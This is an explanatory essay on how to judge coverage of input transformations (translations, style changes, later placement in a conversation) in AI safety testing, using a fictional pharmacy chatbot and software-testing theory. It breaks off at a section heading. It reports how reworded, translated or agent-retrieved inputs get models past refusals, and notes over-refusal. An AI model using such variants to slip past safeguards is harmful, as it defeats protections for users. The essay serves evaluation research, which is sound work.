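# What adequate coverage of input transformations would mean for AI safety testing

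## Testing an AI system with altered versions of the same request

In AI safety testing, an input transformation is a rule that changes how a request is presented but not what the user is asking for. Examples include translating the request into another language, rewriting it in a formal style, and sending it late in a conversation instead of at the start. Testers use transformations because a system that refuses a harmful request in one form may comply with it in another. There are far more possible forms than anyone can try, so every such test misses some. Coverage is the share of a declared list of items that the tests have exercised at least once, and an adequacy criterion is a rule for how much testing is enough. Software engineers have worked on such rules for decades, but the rules for AI systems are much less settled.

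Most of these systems are chatbots built on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of the text they receive. Developers train these models further to decline certain requests, and often add separate filters. A safety test checks whether the training and filters work.

### How a safety test works

A test starts from a seed request, the original wording of something the system ought to refuse. The tester either sends it unchanged or applies one or more transformations and sends the resulting variant. A judge then decides whether the system's response is a failure. The judge may be a person, a simple rule such as a search for certain words, or a second language model. The failure rate is the share of cases that the judge marks as failures, and papers on deliberate attacks usually call it the attack success rate. *Comparison requires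 valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses P for the seed request, τ for the transformation, L for the system and J for the judge. The outcome of one trial is then J(L(τ(P)); P), which equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. P appears again after the semicolon because the judge has to compare the response with the aim of the original request, so a fluent answer to a different question does not count as a failure.

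Choosing seed requests is hard because people can disagree about which requests are unsafe. *PowerBench* (2026) describes SORRY-Bench, a refusal test with 440 requests in 44 categories, each of which someone had to judge unsafe. When Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that another research group had labelled as forbidden political activity, they found one clear violation of the policy, seven borderline cases and two requests that broke no rule. A test that relies on those labels would count a chatbot's answers to the last two as failures, even though answering them is acceptable.

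Judges also make mistakes, which affect the measured failure rate. Let α be the true failure rate, t the share of real failures that the judge catches, and f the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. The reported failure rate will then be, on average, tα + f(1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail half the time, with a judge that is right about 80% of the responses from each. The reported rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more failures than it wrongly flags for the first system and does the opposite for the second. (The 60% corresponds to t = 0.9 and f = 0.3.) Comparing these rates would lead someone to conclude wrongly that the first system is safer.

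A chatbot that refused everything would pass any test of only harmful requests. Testers therefore also send harmless requests and count how many the system refuses. *PowerBench* notes, from earlier tests of this kind, that models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones too.

### Red-team and compliance evaluations

In a red-team evaluation, people or programs search for ways to make a system fail. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early large one at the AI company Anthropic. In open-ended conversations on topics they chose themselves, 324 crowdworkers tried to get several models to behave badly, producing 38,961 recorded attacks. After each turn, the workers picked the more harmful of two responses, and at the end they rated their success from 0 to 4. About 80% of the attacks came from around 50 workers,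 so the collection largely reflects what those workers thought of trying.

A compliance evaluation is a test meant to show that a system meets a stated rule or standard. The tester decides in advance what the requests will be and how to judge the responses, and can reuse the same set on other systems. Part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 comes close to this, with the company's own usage policy as the rule. On single requests, the new model gave harmless responses slightly less often than Claude Opus 5, mainly on requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, which Anthropic reported separately, the model improved on biological weapons and got worse on tracking and surveillance.

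The difference matters when someone wants to use the results as evidence, because a red team that finds nothing may have tested a safe system or may have run out of time. A 2023 US executive order, which the next administration revoked, relied heavily on red-teaming and defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six published exercises and found no agreed scope or reporting standard. The organisers of only three had made examples of the harmful output public. Crowdworkers with limited time tended to stay in areas where harmful output was easy to get, so harder areas may have gone untested. The paper also cites an older warning from computer security that red-teaming "is not an audit", and that treating it as one may make people less willing to share what they know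 about weaknesses.

### Why one refusal settles little

A chatbot that refuses a seed request once may still answer a variant. Ordinary differences in wording can change whether a model refuses, even when nobody is trying to attack it. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) tested models' recommendations of doctors, nursing homes, restaurants and other providers. When the question asked for a list, the models never refused in any field. When two other phrasings framed the same question around advice or trust, they refused 64% to 84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes.

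Models show the same sensitivity when requests are harmful. *Mood Matters* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) found that refusal in 16 open models depended partly on the grammatical form of the request. Training on more varied sentences cut the worst-case failure rate from 85% to 8%. The language of the request can matter too. *PowerBench* cites a 2023 finding that GPT-4 complied with unsafe requests in languages with little training data after refusing them in English. It also cites Marx and Dunaiski (2026), who found that language significantly affected harmful output in conversations of several turns but not in single requests, so a test that used translations only as opening messages would have missed the effect.

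Many existing tests cannot detect any of this because they score each request on its own. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) makes this point about tests of excessive refusal, which measure how often a model refuses but not whether a small rewording with the same meaning would change its decision.

Even identical text can get different responses on different tries. Most chatbots pick each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, each at four temperatures with five random starting points, and had a language model classify the 70,080 responses as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, the classification changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. At temperature zero, where the model should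 always pick the most likely word, it still changed for 5% to 12%, although the classifying model caused some of those changes.

The reliability of a one-try test depends on the temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four models, a single try matched the verdict from repeated tries 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% of the time at temperature 1. Stability also varied by topic. Of the 112 requests that Larsen classed as concerning copyright, 89% were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of 20 tries agreed; none of the 15 about self-harm were. Models seem to be least consistent on requests that people would also disagree about whether to call harmful. That is somewhat reassuring, but a model that has consistently refused a request may still have a small chance of failing. If each independent try has a 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 392 tries is 1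 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

### Evidence from ordinary questions

Larsen and Klerings and colleagues worked with open models, most of them small by current standards. Good recent evidence on the strongest models comes from questions unrelated to harm. *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind study (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each built from one seed question. A model tries each question four times and gets credit for a family only if all 16 answers are right (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

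On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants, their scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. If errors fell at random, a model with 97% accuracy per answer would get sixteen answers in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The real scores are well above that, so the errors must be clustered, with the models failing repeatedly on a few families and hardly ever on the others. Testers can easily reproduce clustered failures once they find them, but they can also easily miss them altogether if the test doesn't include the right family.

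Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so the gap is probably wider than it would be on everyday questions. Some of the variants also change the objects or the layout, which changes the correct answer, whereas a transformation in a safety test keeps the underlying request the same. The exam also measures reliability, in the sense of consistently correct output, rather than safety. How well a model counts mugs doesn't show whether it would refuse harmful requests.

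A second set of ordinary questions suggests that the problem lies partly in the measurement, since a single wording gives a noisy result even when nobody is trying to fool the model. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on 2,365 multiple-choice questions in 32 configurations, varying the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. For every model, question difficulty measured under a single configuration had a reliability of at most 0.65, where 1 is perfect. Averaging over all 32 configurations raised the reliability to 0.85 or more for every model that did better than guessing.

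### The forged prescription

A fictional chatbot answers customers' questions for a chain of pharmacies. Its operator's one firm rule is that it must refuse to help anyone forge a prescription. A tester writes several seed requests that ask for such help in plain English, then varies five features of each. Each of these features is called a factor, and each value of a factor is called a level.

| Factor | Levels |
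|---|---|
| Language | English, Spanish, Hindi, Swahili |
| Writing style | plain, formal, chatty, terse |
| Stated purpose | none, curiosity, schoolwork, work |
| Format | single question, short paragraph, numbered list, email |
| Place in the conversation | first, third, sixth or tenth message |

Taking one level from each row gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 1,024 variants of each seed request, including the unchanged original. Together they form the transformation space, which is the set of variants the tester has declared in scope. The space excludes nearly every language and any style or purpose the tester did not think of. Adding a fifth level to each factor would raise the count to 3,125.

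The tester also has to define refusal, and could use the definition in *PowerBench*. *PowerBench* defines a refusal as a response that declines, gives only vague or off-topic text, or steers towards a different goal. Any response that helps with the forgery, in any language, is a failure.

### Whether any variant fails, and how often

A test of this chatbot can address two separate questions. Does any variant cause a failure? And how often do variants cause one?

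One failure is enough to show that some variant makes the system fail, however the tester found it. Red teams are good at finding such failures, and Chouldechova and colleagues describe this work as a kind of "existence proof". Showing that no variant causes a failure is far harder, since a system that has refused 1,023 of 1,024 variants may still comply with the last. To estimate how often variants cause failures, the tester needs a rule for choosing which variants to send, enough tries, and a judge with known error rates. A striking example found by a clever attacker adds almost nothing to that estimate.

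The answers can lead to opposite conclusions. If the pharmacy chatbot always fails on one variant and never on the others, its average failure rate across all variants is just under 0.1%, but anyone who finds that variant gets help every time. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar difference in an experiment on two older Llama 2 models. They took 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings. The share of single tries that succeeded stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose steadily with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

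The failure rate also depends on whose requests the tester counts. If nine in ten of the pharmacy's customers write in English and very few in Swahili, a failure that occurs only in Swahili barely changes the overall rate, though customers who write in Swahili may run into it constantly. Weighting all 1,024 variants equally is a choice too, and readers cannot interpret the failure rate until the tester says which weighting it uses.

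## What makes a set of tests adequate

The pharmacy's tester could send all 1,024 variants of each seed request, or fifty of them, or five. An adequacy criterion determines which of these would be enough. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, traces the idea to Goodenough and Gerhart, who made it the central question of software testing in *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975).

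Goodenough and Gerhart counted a test as thorough only if passing it implied that the program had no errors. For that, the criterion for choosing tests must be both reliable and valid. It is reliable if the program either passes every set of tests that satisfies it or fails every one, so the tester's choice among them makes no difference. It is valid if every error in the program would show up in at least one such set. When a criterion has both properties, passing one set proves that the program has no errors, because any error would make the program fail some set, and reliability means it would then fail every set.

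According to Zhu and colleagues, researchers soon recognised that no computable criterion has both properties. Goodenough and Gerhart had shown by example that running every statement of a program, or even every path through it, is usually not enough. Later researchers gave up the guarantee and looked for criteria that testers could apply in practice.

Many of these criteria count parts of the program. Statement coverage requires tests that run every statement at least once. Suppose a program computes a price and then, if the customer is under 18, takes off 10%. One test with a 12-year-old runs every statement. Branch coverage requires every decision to go each way, so it also needs a test with an adult, for whom the program skips the discount. Path coverage requires tests that follow every route from start to finish, and the number of tests needed grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no decisions in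 a row can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, although two tests (one with ten yeses, one with ten noes) would cover all the branches.

*Axiomatizing Software Test Data Adequacy* (Weyuker, 1986) points out that a set of tests that covers every path also covers every branch, and a set that covers every branch also covers every statement. One criterion subsumes another when satisfying the first guarantees satisfying the second. For the pharmacy, sending every combination of language and writing style subsumes sending every language.

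A criterion that subsumes another is stricter, but tests that meet it won't always find more errors. Suppose a discount is meant for customers under 18, but the programmer wrote "18 or under" by mistake. A tester who wants only statement coverage might try a single 18-year-old, see the discount and notice the error. A tester who meets the stricter criterion of branch coverage with a 12-year-old and a 40-year-old would miss it. Both criteria leave the choice of inputs to the tester, and here that choice mattered more than the criterion.

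### Stopping rules and measurements

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two uses of an adequacy criterion. As a stopping rule, it is a function C(p, s, t) that takes a program p, its specification s and a test set t, and returns true or false. As a measurement, it returns a number from 0 to 1. A tester can always turn the measurement into a stopping rule by choosing a threshold r and stopping once the number reaches r.

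If the pharmacy's tester has sent 768 of the 1,024 variants, coverage of the full list is 0.75. With r = 0.9, the tester has to send at least 922 in total. The measurement doesn't show whether 0.9 is the right threshold, so someone has to choose it on other grounds, such as the harm a missed failure could do.

In everyday use, measuring coverage is often most helpful for showing what hasn't been tested. The textbook chapter *Structural Testing* observes that testers are usually less interested in whether they are done than in what the unmet items suggest they should test next. If the pharmacy's tester has sent no emails in Swahili, those are an obvious next test. This use needs no threshold, and most of the objections to treating coverage as a guarantee don't apply to it.

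Without a criterion for adequacy, people stop testing for worse reasons. Weyuker quotes an older complaint that the two most common stopping rules were running out of time and having every test pass, and that both were "meaningless and counterproductive". The first depends on the schedule, and the second rewards writing easy tests. More than a decade later, Zhu and colleagues found that testing still commonly ended when money or time ran out.

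Coverage does not depend on whether the tests passed. A chatbot could help with the forgery in all 1,024 variants and the tests would still have 100% coverage. Readers therefore need the coverage figure to know how much was tested and the failure rate to know how often the chatbot failed.

### Weyuker's axioms

Weyuker proposed axioms that any sensible adequacy criterion should satisfy. The axioms concern criteria based on a program's code, but several are also useful for testing chatbots.

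| Axiom | What it requires of a criterion |
|---|---|
| Applicability | Every program has some finite set of tests that is adequate |
| Non-exhaustive applicability | For at least one program, a set that leaves out some inputs is adequate |
| Monotonicity | Adding tests to an adequate set leaves it adequate |
| Inadequate empty set | Running no tests is never adequate |
| Antiextensionality | Some pairs of programs with identical outputs need different tests |
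| General multiple change | Some pairs of programs with the same structure but different details need different tests |
| Antidecomposition | Tests that are adequate for a whole program can be inadequate for one of its parts |
| Anticomposition | Tests that are adequate for each part can be inadequate for the parts combined |

Monotonicity explains why coverage has to ignore whether the tests passed. Suppose a set counted as adequate only if the program passed every test in it, and suppose a program has an adequate set but fails on some other input. By monotonicity, the set remains adequate when the tester adds that input. But then the program must pass on it, which is a contradiction. Under such a criterion, only a program that is correct on every input could have an adequate set of tests, so Weyuker concluded that passing should not be part of the definition.

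Statement, branch and path coverage all fail the applicability axiom, because a program may contain code that no input can reach. A tester who has covered 80% of the branches may not know whether the other 20% need better tests or are unreachable, and no algorithm can determine this for every program. The pharmacy could face a simple version of this problem. If its chatbot ended every conversation after eight messages, nobody could send a request as the tenth message, so a quarter of the 1,024 variants would be impossible. Coverage could never exceed 75% until the tester removed them from the list.

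The last two axioms matter for any chatbot that combines a model with a separate filter. If the filter blocks most of the test requests before they reach the model, a thorough test of the whole system barely tests the model. That becomes a problem if the pharmacy later changes the filter. Testing the filter and the model separately isn't enough either, because the filter may let through the requests that the model handles badly.

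Weyuker also asked whether adequacy should depend on who will use the program. Her example is a text formatter intended only for secretaries. She decided against lighter testing of the features secretaries don't need, because people find uses for features that nobody was expected to use. Under an unweighted coverage criterion, the pharmacy's Swahili variants likewise count as much as the English ones, no matter how few customers write in Swahili.

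A list of variants does badly on antiextensionality and general multiple change because it requires the same tests for every chatbot, whether its developer trained it carefully in Swahili or not at all. This makes products easier to compare, but it takes no account of how a particular model works. A criterion that did would have to be based on the model's internals, as some newer criteria are.

### From full coverage to a safe system

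People who cite high coverage as evidence of safety are relying on an argument that they rarely spell out. Call each entry on the tester's declared list a cell. One of the pharmacy's cells holds formal Swahili emails that mention schoolwork and arrive as the third message. A cell contains many possible texts, since even one seed request has many formal Swahili translations. The argument then needs four premises:

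1. The declared cells contain every input that matters.
2. Inputs in one cell pass or fail together.
3. One run shows how the system behaves on an input.
4. The judge is right.

Suppose the tester sends one input from each cell and the judge passes every response. The judge is right to pass them, and one run is enough to show how the system treats an input, so every tested input passes. Every input that matters belongs to some cell, and inputs in a cell pass or fail together, so all inputs that matter pass.

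The reasoning is valid, so whether full coverage establishes safety depends on its four premises, none of which fully holds for a language model.

A chatbot accepts almost any text, and nobody has a complete list of the features of a text that could affect its behaviour. *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) observes that dividing inputs into cells and testing each one can be no better than the information used to define the cells, and a tester has no information about a weakness that nobody suspects. The tester can avoid this problem by claiming only that every input in a declared space passes. The list of cells is then complete by definition, but if the space includes only English, the result doesn't cover a customer who writes in French.

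Hamlet and Taylor call a cell, or group of inputs, homogeneous if the program succeeds on all its members or fails on all of them. They show that perfectly homogeneous cells would be of no use to a tester, using the example of a program that takes three side lengths and names the type of triangle. If all members of each cell should get the same answer and do get the same answer, one test per cell would prove the program correct. But a tester who tries sides of 3, 3 and 3 and sees "equilateral" can't know whether the program gives the wrong answer for some other equilateral triangle, which would then belong to a different cell. To rule that out, the tester would already need a proof that the program is correct.

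When cells are imperfect, their benefit depends on how the failures are spread. Suppose an input space has 100 cells of equal size and 1% of all inputs fail. If the failures fill exactly one cell, a tester who tries one input per cell is certain to find a failure, while one who tries 100 random inputs has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If instead 1% of the inputs in every cell fail, both testers have a 63% chance and the cells add nothing. This fits Hamlet and Taylor's finding that cells help most when testers draw them narrowly around failures they have reason to expect. They also concluded that the usual cells have little value for gaining confidence from passing tests. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) argues that some of this literature's conclusions about the inefficiency of testing by cells are incorrect.

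There is evidence for both patterns in language models. In the study of provider recommendations, refusals depended on whether a question asked for a list or for advice, yet both could count as plain English single questions in the pharmacy's table. Grammatical form, which mattered in the tests by Klerings and colleagues, is not one of the pharmacy's five factors either, so each cell mixes forms that a model may treat differently. The failures in *Humanity's First Exam*, however, clustered in a few families of similar questions. If a tester could draw cells around such families, one test per cell would find many of the failures, even though the cells would still be far from homogeneous.

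A conventional program usually gives the same output for the same input, and Weyuker's definitions assume a single output for each input. A chatbot instead has a probability of failing on each input, as Larsen's repeated tries showed. "Passes" would have to mean something like "fails less than once in a thousand tries", which one run per input cannot show.

Anyone can check the triangle program's answer against a definition, but deciding whether a response helps with forgery takes judgement, and the judge's errors can shift the results, as in the example from Chouldechova and colleagues.

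These weaknesses compound. Suppose that half the wordings in a cell are dangerous, that the chatbot fails on a dangerous wording half the time, and that the judge catches 90% of failures. If these chances are independent, a single test reveals the problem with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 22.5%. More than three times out of four, the tester would tick off the cell without finding the problem. Repeating tests in each cell would help a lot, but it wouldn't raise coverage in the basic sense, because one test is enough for a cell to count as covered.

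Hamlet and Taylor don't recommend giving up on cells. They distinguish tests meant to find failures, where strange inputs are appropriate, from tests meant to give confidence in daily use, which have to resemble daily use. They also say that testing by cells is the only way to look for catastrophic failures too rare to turn up in ordinary use. Much of AI safety testing concerns such failures, so cells are worth having even though testing every one of them proves little.

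### Whether higher coverage finds more faults

Coverage could still be a useful sign, though not a guarantee, if test sets with higher coverage tended to find more faults. For ordinary code, researchers can check this by planting faults and counting how many each test set detects.

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) compared code coverage with fault detection in five Java programs, the largest with 724,089 lines of code. A tool generated about 148,000 faulty copies of the programs, each with one small change such as a reversed condition. They then drew 31,000 random test sets, in fixed sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests, from the tests that the programs' developers had written. For each set they measured three kinds of code coverage, including one close to the standard for critical aircraft software, and the share of faulty copies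 that the set detected. They excluded copies that the developers' full set of tests could not detect, assuming that the change did not affect the program's output.

The researchers compared coverage with fault detection using Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when the rankings match, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Across sets of all sizes, tau was between 0.79 and 0.95, which is strong agreement. Because larger sets both cover more code and detect more faults, the researchers also compared only sets with the same number of tests, and the relationship weakened in every program. For Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, tau fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size of the set and the kind of coverage. For Joda Time, which handles dates, it fell to essentially zero.

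The kind of coverage made hardly any difference, although some kinds are much harder to achieve than others. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage is a useful warning, but that high coverage is a poor target and does not show that a test set is good at finding faults.

Holmes later co-wrote a critique of this approach with Chen, Gopinath and others, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). They object that developers write tests to meet some goal, rather than picking them at random until they have exactly 30. Covering more code generally takes more tests, so holding size fixed also removes much of the variation in coverage. The remaining correlation is bound to be weaker, so it is not a fair measure of how much coverage helps.

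Chen and colleagues also describe a statistical problem with studies that correlate a continuous score with whether a test set detects one particular fault, a yes-or-no result. Even when the two are as closely related as possible, the correlation can't reach 1. For a normally distributed score, the maximum is about 0.8, and it drops to 0.58 when only 10% of the sets detect the fault, or when 90% do. A reader could easily mistake a perfect relationship for a moderate one. This is a strong objection to those studies, but it applies less directly to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who compared rankings of two continuous scores.

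The critique also describes a study by Gopinath and others, published in the same year as Inozemtseva and Holmes's, that found the opposite. They examined the complete, unmodified test sets of 250 Java projects and found that statement coverage was strongly correlated with the detection of planted faults. Adding the size of the test set did not improve the prediction of fault detection.

The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since both found that test sets with higher coverage usually detect more faults. They disagree about whether it makes sense to ask what coverage contributes beyond the number of tests, and Chen and colleagues make a good case that this can't be answered by comparing random sets of equal size. Readers of a safety report still have a practical reason to ask. A tester who covers the pharmacy's whole list has sent at least 1,024 requests per seed, and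 that many requests of almost any kind would find some failures. To learn what the list contributed, the tester could send another 1,024 rewordings chosen without it and compare the kinds of failure found.

### Coverage inside the model

Code coverage measures which parts of a program the tests have run. A language model has no comparable statements or branches that handle particular requests. It passes every input through layers of simple units called neurons, each of which produces a number called its activation. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. Researchers first developed it for much smaller networks, such as image classifiers. Later versions count the neurons that are among the most active in their layer, or the distinct patterns of activation that appear.

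*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the software engineering conference ICSE 2025, tested these measures on four open models. Several were impractical because they need the range of every neuron's activation over all the training data, and storing the internal states for just 8,000 queries took 5.2 terabytes. To test the remaining five, the researchers started with 1,500 ordinary questions and added either 500 paraphrases of those questions or 500 attack prompts, which are harmful requests written to get past the model's training. A good measure should rise little for the paraphrases and a lot for the attacks.

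Basic neuron coverage did roughly that. In the attention layers, the parts of the model that relate words to one another, it rose by 3.2% on average for paraphrases and 15.2% for attacks. A measure that counts distinct patterns of the most active neurons rose by 33% for both. Adding 500 prompts to 1,500 is also a 33% increase, so this measure counted nearly every new prompt as a new pattern and reflected little more than the number of prompts.

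However, the difference between 3.2% and 15.2% is hard to interpret. Attack prompts differ from everyday questions in topic, length and style, and the researchers did not add 500 new everyday questions for comparison, so some of the rise may just reflect unfamiliar text. The measures also rose for attacks on the two models without safety training, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that the attacks' unusual templates may be part of the reason.

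In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticize neuron-level measures more generally. In image recognition, the typical danger is a tiny change to the pixels that makes the network give a wrong answer, and activations are a natural place to look for that. In text, the danger lies in what the request means. Any change of subject activates different neurons, whether or not it is relevant to safety, so high coverage may show only that the tests were varied.

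Their alternative, RACC (Representation-Aware Coverage Criteria), measures coverage along a few directions in the model's internal state. It works in three stages.

First, the tester gives the model a calibration set of 100 harmful prompts and records the internal states of its middle layers. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, reduces these states to 64 directions. RACC treats each direction as a safety concept.

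Next, the tester runs the prompts under evaluation and measures how far each one shifts the model's internal state along each direction. The score for prompt x on the j-th direction is fⱼ(x) = vⱼᵀ(h(x) − μ₀), where vⱼ is the direction, h(x) is the model's internal state for the prompt, and μ₀ is the average state over the calibration set.

Finally, RACC turns the scores into six coverage figures. The simplest is the share of directions on which at least one prompt scores above a threshold. Another is the share of pairs of directions for which a single prompt scores high on both. For a third, RACC divides the calibration prompts into 32 clusters and counts how many the test prompts reach.

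Wei and colleagues tested this on three open models with about 7 billion parameters each, using harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and ORBench. They started with a set of plain harmful requests, added prompts of different kinds, and compared the average change in RACC's six figures with the average change in five neuron-level measures.

| Prompts added to the base set | RACC, SORRY-Bench | Neuron-level, SORRY-Bench | RACC, ORBench | Neuron-level, ORBench |
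|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attack prompts | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |
| More plain harmful requests | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Reworded copies of harmful requests | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless requests | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |

The neuron-level average rose most for harmless requests, which add nothing to a test of whether a model refuses harmful ones. A tester who relied on it could raise the measured coverage of a safety test by adding everyday questions. When Wei and colleagues replaced some of the harmful requests with harmless ones, which makes the test worse, the neuron-level average still rose, by 17% on SORRY-Bench and 30% on ORBench, while RACC's fell by 5% and 10%. Almost all of the increase came from the other four measures in the average, because basic neuron coverage was already at 99% or more for the base set.

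This finding can be reconciled with that of Zhou and colleagues, who rated neuron coverage fairly well. They started with ordinary questions and added attacks, while Wei and colleagues started with harmful requests and added ordinary questions. In both experiments, the neuron-level measures rose when the new text was unlike the text already in the set. The rise looked like sensitivity to danger when the new text was attacks, but like an error when it was ordinary questions.

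RACC is clearly better at ignoring irrelevant prompts, but the evidence that it detects attacks is weaker. On SORRY-Bench, attack prompts raised its average by 7.7%, only slightly more than the 5.8% from the same number of plain harmful requests. For Vicuna, one of the three models, the two figures were nearly identical. The 64 directions may also reflect topic as much as danger, because the calibration set contains only harmful prompts and the analysis finds the main ways those prompts differ from one another.

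In another experiment, Wei and colleagues calibrated RACC on two categories of harm, then measured test sets about either those categories or two others. The average of the three figures for combinations of concepts was 34% lower for the other two categories. They present this as a strength because it shows that RACC measures what the tester calibrated it for. It also means that RACC still depends on a declared list. A type of harm missing from the calibration set may have no direction of its own, and the omission won't show in the coverage figure.

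The paper's closest test of whether higher coverage finds more failures is an experiment in choosing which prompts to run first. From a pool in which 70% of the attack prompts had failed, the researchers picked batches in order of how much coverage each would add. Halfway through, RACC's versions had selected between 110 and 115 successful attacks on average, compared with an average of 89 for the neuron-level methods. In another task, picking useful prompts from a pool in which half were reworded or harmless, the neuron-level methods did worse than chance on average. So RACC can help a tester with limited time decide what to try next, but the experiment does not show how many failures remain once RACC's coverage is high.

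All of these measures require the model's activations. Anyone can obtain those for open models, and both papers used only open models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. An outside tester who can only exchange messages with a commercial chatbot cannot compute these measures. If the pharmacy's chatbot runs on a closed model, the pharmacy would have to ask the model's developer for the figures, which would not cover any filter the pharmacy had added.

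## Defining the set of transformations to be covered

The pharmacy's tester has 1,024 variants to cover because someone chose five factors with four levels each. A tester who had listed fifty variants, or fifty thousand, would report a different coverage figure for the same tests.

### Why the list has no natural end

*Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines each transformation Tₘ as a function that turns a seed request q into a variant q′ = Tₘ(q). Its Chinese-language safety test has 538 seeds, half questions and half statements, and 21 transformations, including translation and role-play. Twelve transformations apply to every seed and the other nine only to statements, which gives 12 × 538 + 9 × 269 = 8,877 variants.

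The transformation space is everything that a chosen set of functions can produce from the seeds, within the limits the tester declares. Yang and colleagues' space has only 8,877 members because they apply one transformation at a time. Without that limit, functions can be chained, with each one taking the previous one's output as its input. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), which is not about safety, also uses 21 simple text-editing functions. They form 21² = 441 ordered pairs, 194,481 chains of four and more than 4 million chains of five. The order can matter, since shortening a request and then translating it may give a different text from translating it first.

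Many transformations also have settings. For example, testing a request later in a conversation means choosing a message number, and there is no obvious point at which to stop trying later ones. For spelling mistakes, O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, a guide for people who test US military systems, suggests varying the number of typos, the importance of the misspelled word (three levels) and the type of mistake (seven levels). The last two settings combine to give 21 kinds of typo, and testers must also choose how many typos to include.

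*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) splits language into four factors: whether the text mixes languages, which script it uses, whether it has passed through an intermediate language, and whether the harm depends on local norms. The number of languages is also a problem. Most multilingual safety tests cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers.

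If a system accepts images, the list grows again. *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) starts from an existing test with 1,680 harmful questions. Each appears as plain text, as a picture of text, and as text laid over a generated image, which makes 5,040 items. Covering all 12 of the study's languages would take 60,480 items. For speech, a tester would also have to consider accents and background noise.

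Some systems also read text that the user didn't write. An agent (a model that can use tools such as a web browser) may read a web page before it answers. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) compared responses to harmful English requests when the page was in English or another language. With translated pages, refusals fell from 49.1% to 43.2% among models with private weights, and from 21.6% to 14.1% among models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They rose slightly among models with 27 to 31 billion parameters, but those runs used different limits for the two conditions. A tester who varied only the user's message would have missed these changes. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, adds that people who translate agent tests must decide which parts of the tools, such as their names, to translate.

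Chatbots have too many possible inputs to test them all, even though every chatbot has a maximum input length that makes the number finite. Ten words chosen freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10⁴⁰ different texts.

### Choosing the denominator

Coverage is the share of the declared list of transformations that has been tested. If the list were infinite, coverage would be zero however long the tester worked, so any percentage above zero depends on a finite list that someone chose.

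Suppose the pharmacy's tester has sent all 768 variants in English, Spanish and Hindi, which gives 75% coverage. Deleting Swahili from the list would raise coverage to 100%. Keeping Swahili and adding a fifth level to every factor would lower it to 24.6%. The tests and the chatbot's answers are the same in all three cases.

The choice of transformations also affects the failure rate. The four models that Yang and colleagues tested responded unsafely to 0.93–3.35% of the seeds and 11.68–30.05% of the variants. Across the four models, the unsafe share ranged from about 6% for one transformation to 91% for another. Removing the worst transformation from the list would lower every model's failure rate.

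Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, encountered the denominator problem when they asked how many versions of a request are enough. They sent 370 harmful requests to five models in the original English and in four other forms: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages, and an indirect question. On average, one form chosen at random revealed 53% of the requests that failed in at least one form. Three forms revealed 85%, and all five, by definition, revealed 100%.

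The 100% is true by definition, because the researchers counted only failures that at least one of the five forms revealed. A sixth form might have revealed many more failures, and the 85% would then have been too high. Zhou, Yao and colleagues say that their forms are not a sample from any defined population. Three of the four new forms came from the same machine-translation software, so the forms may be less varied than they seem.

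### When a variant is still the same request

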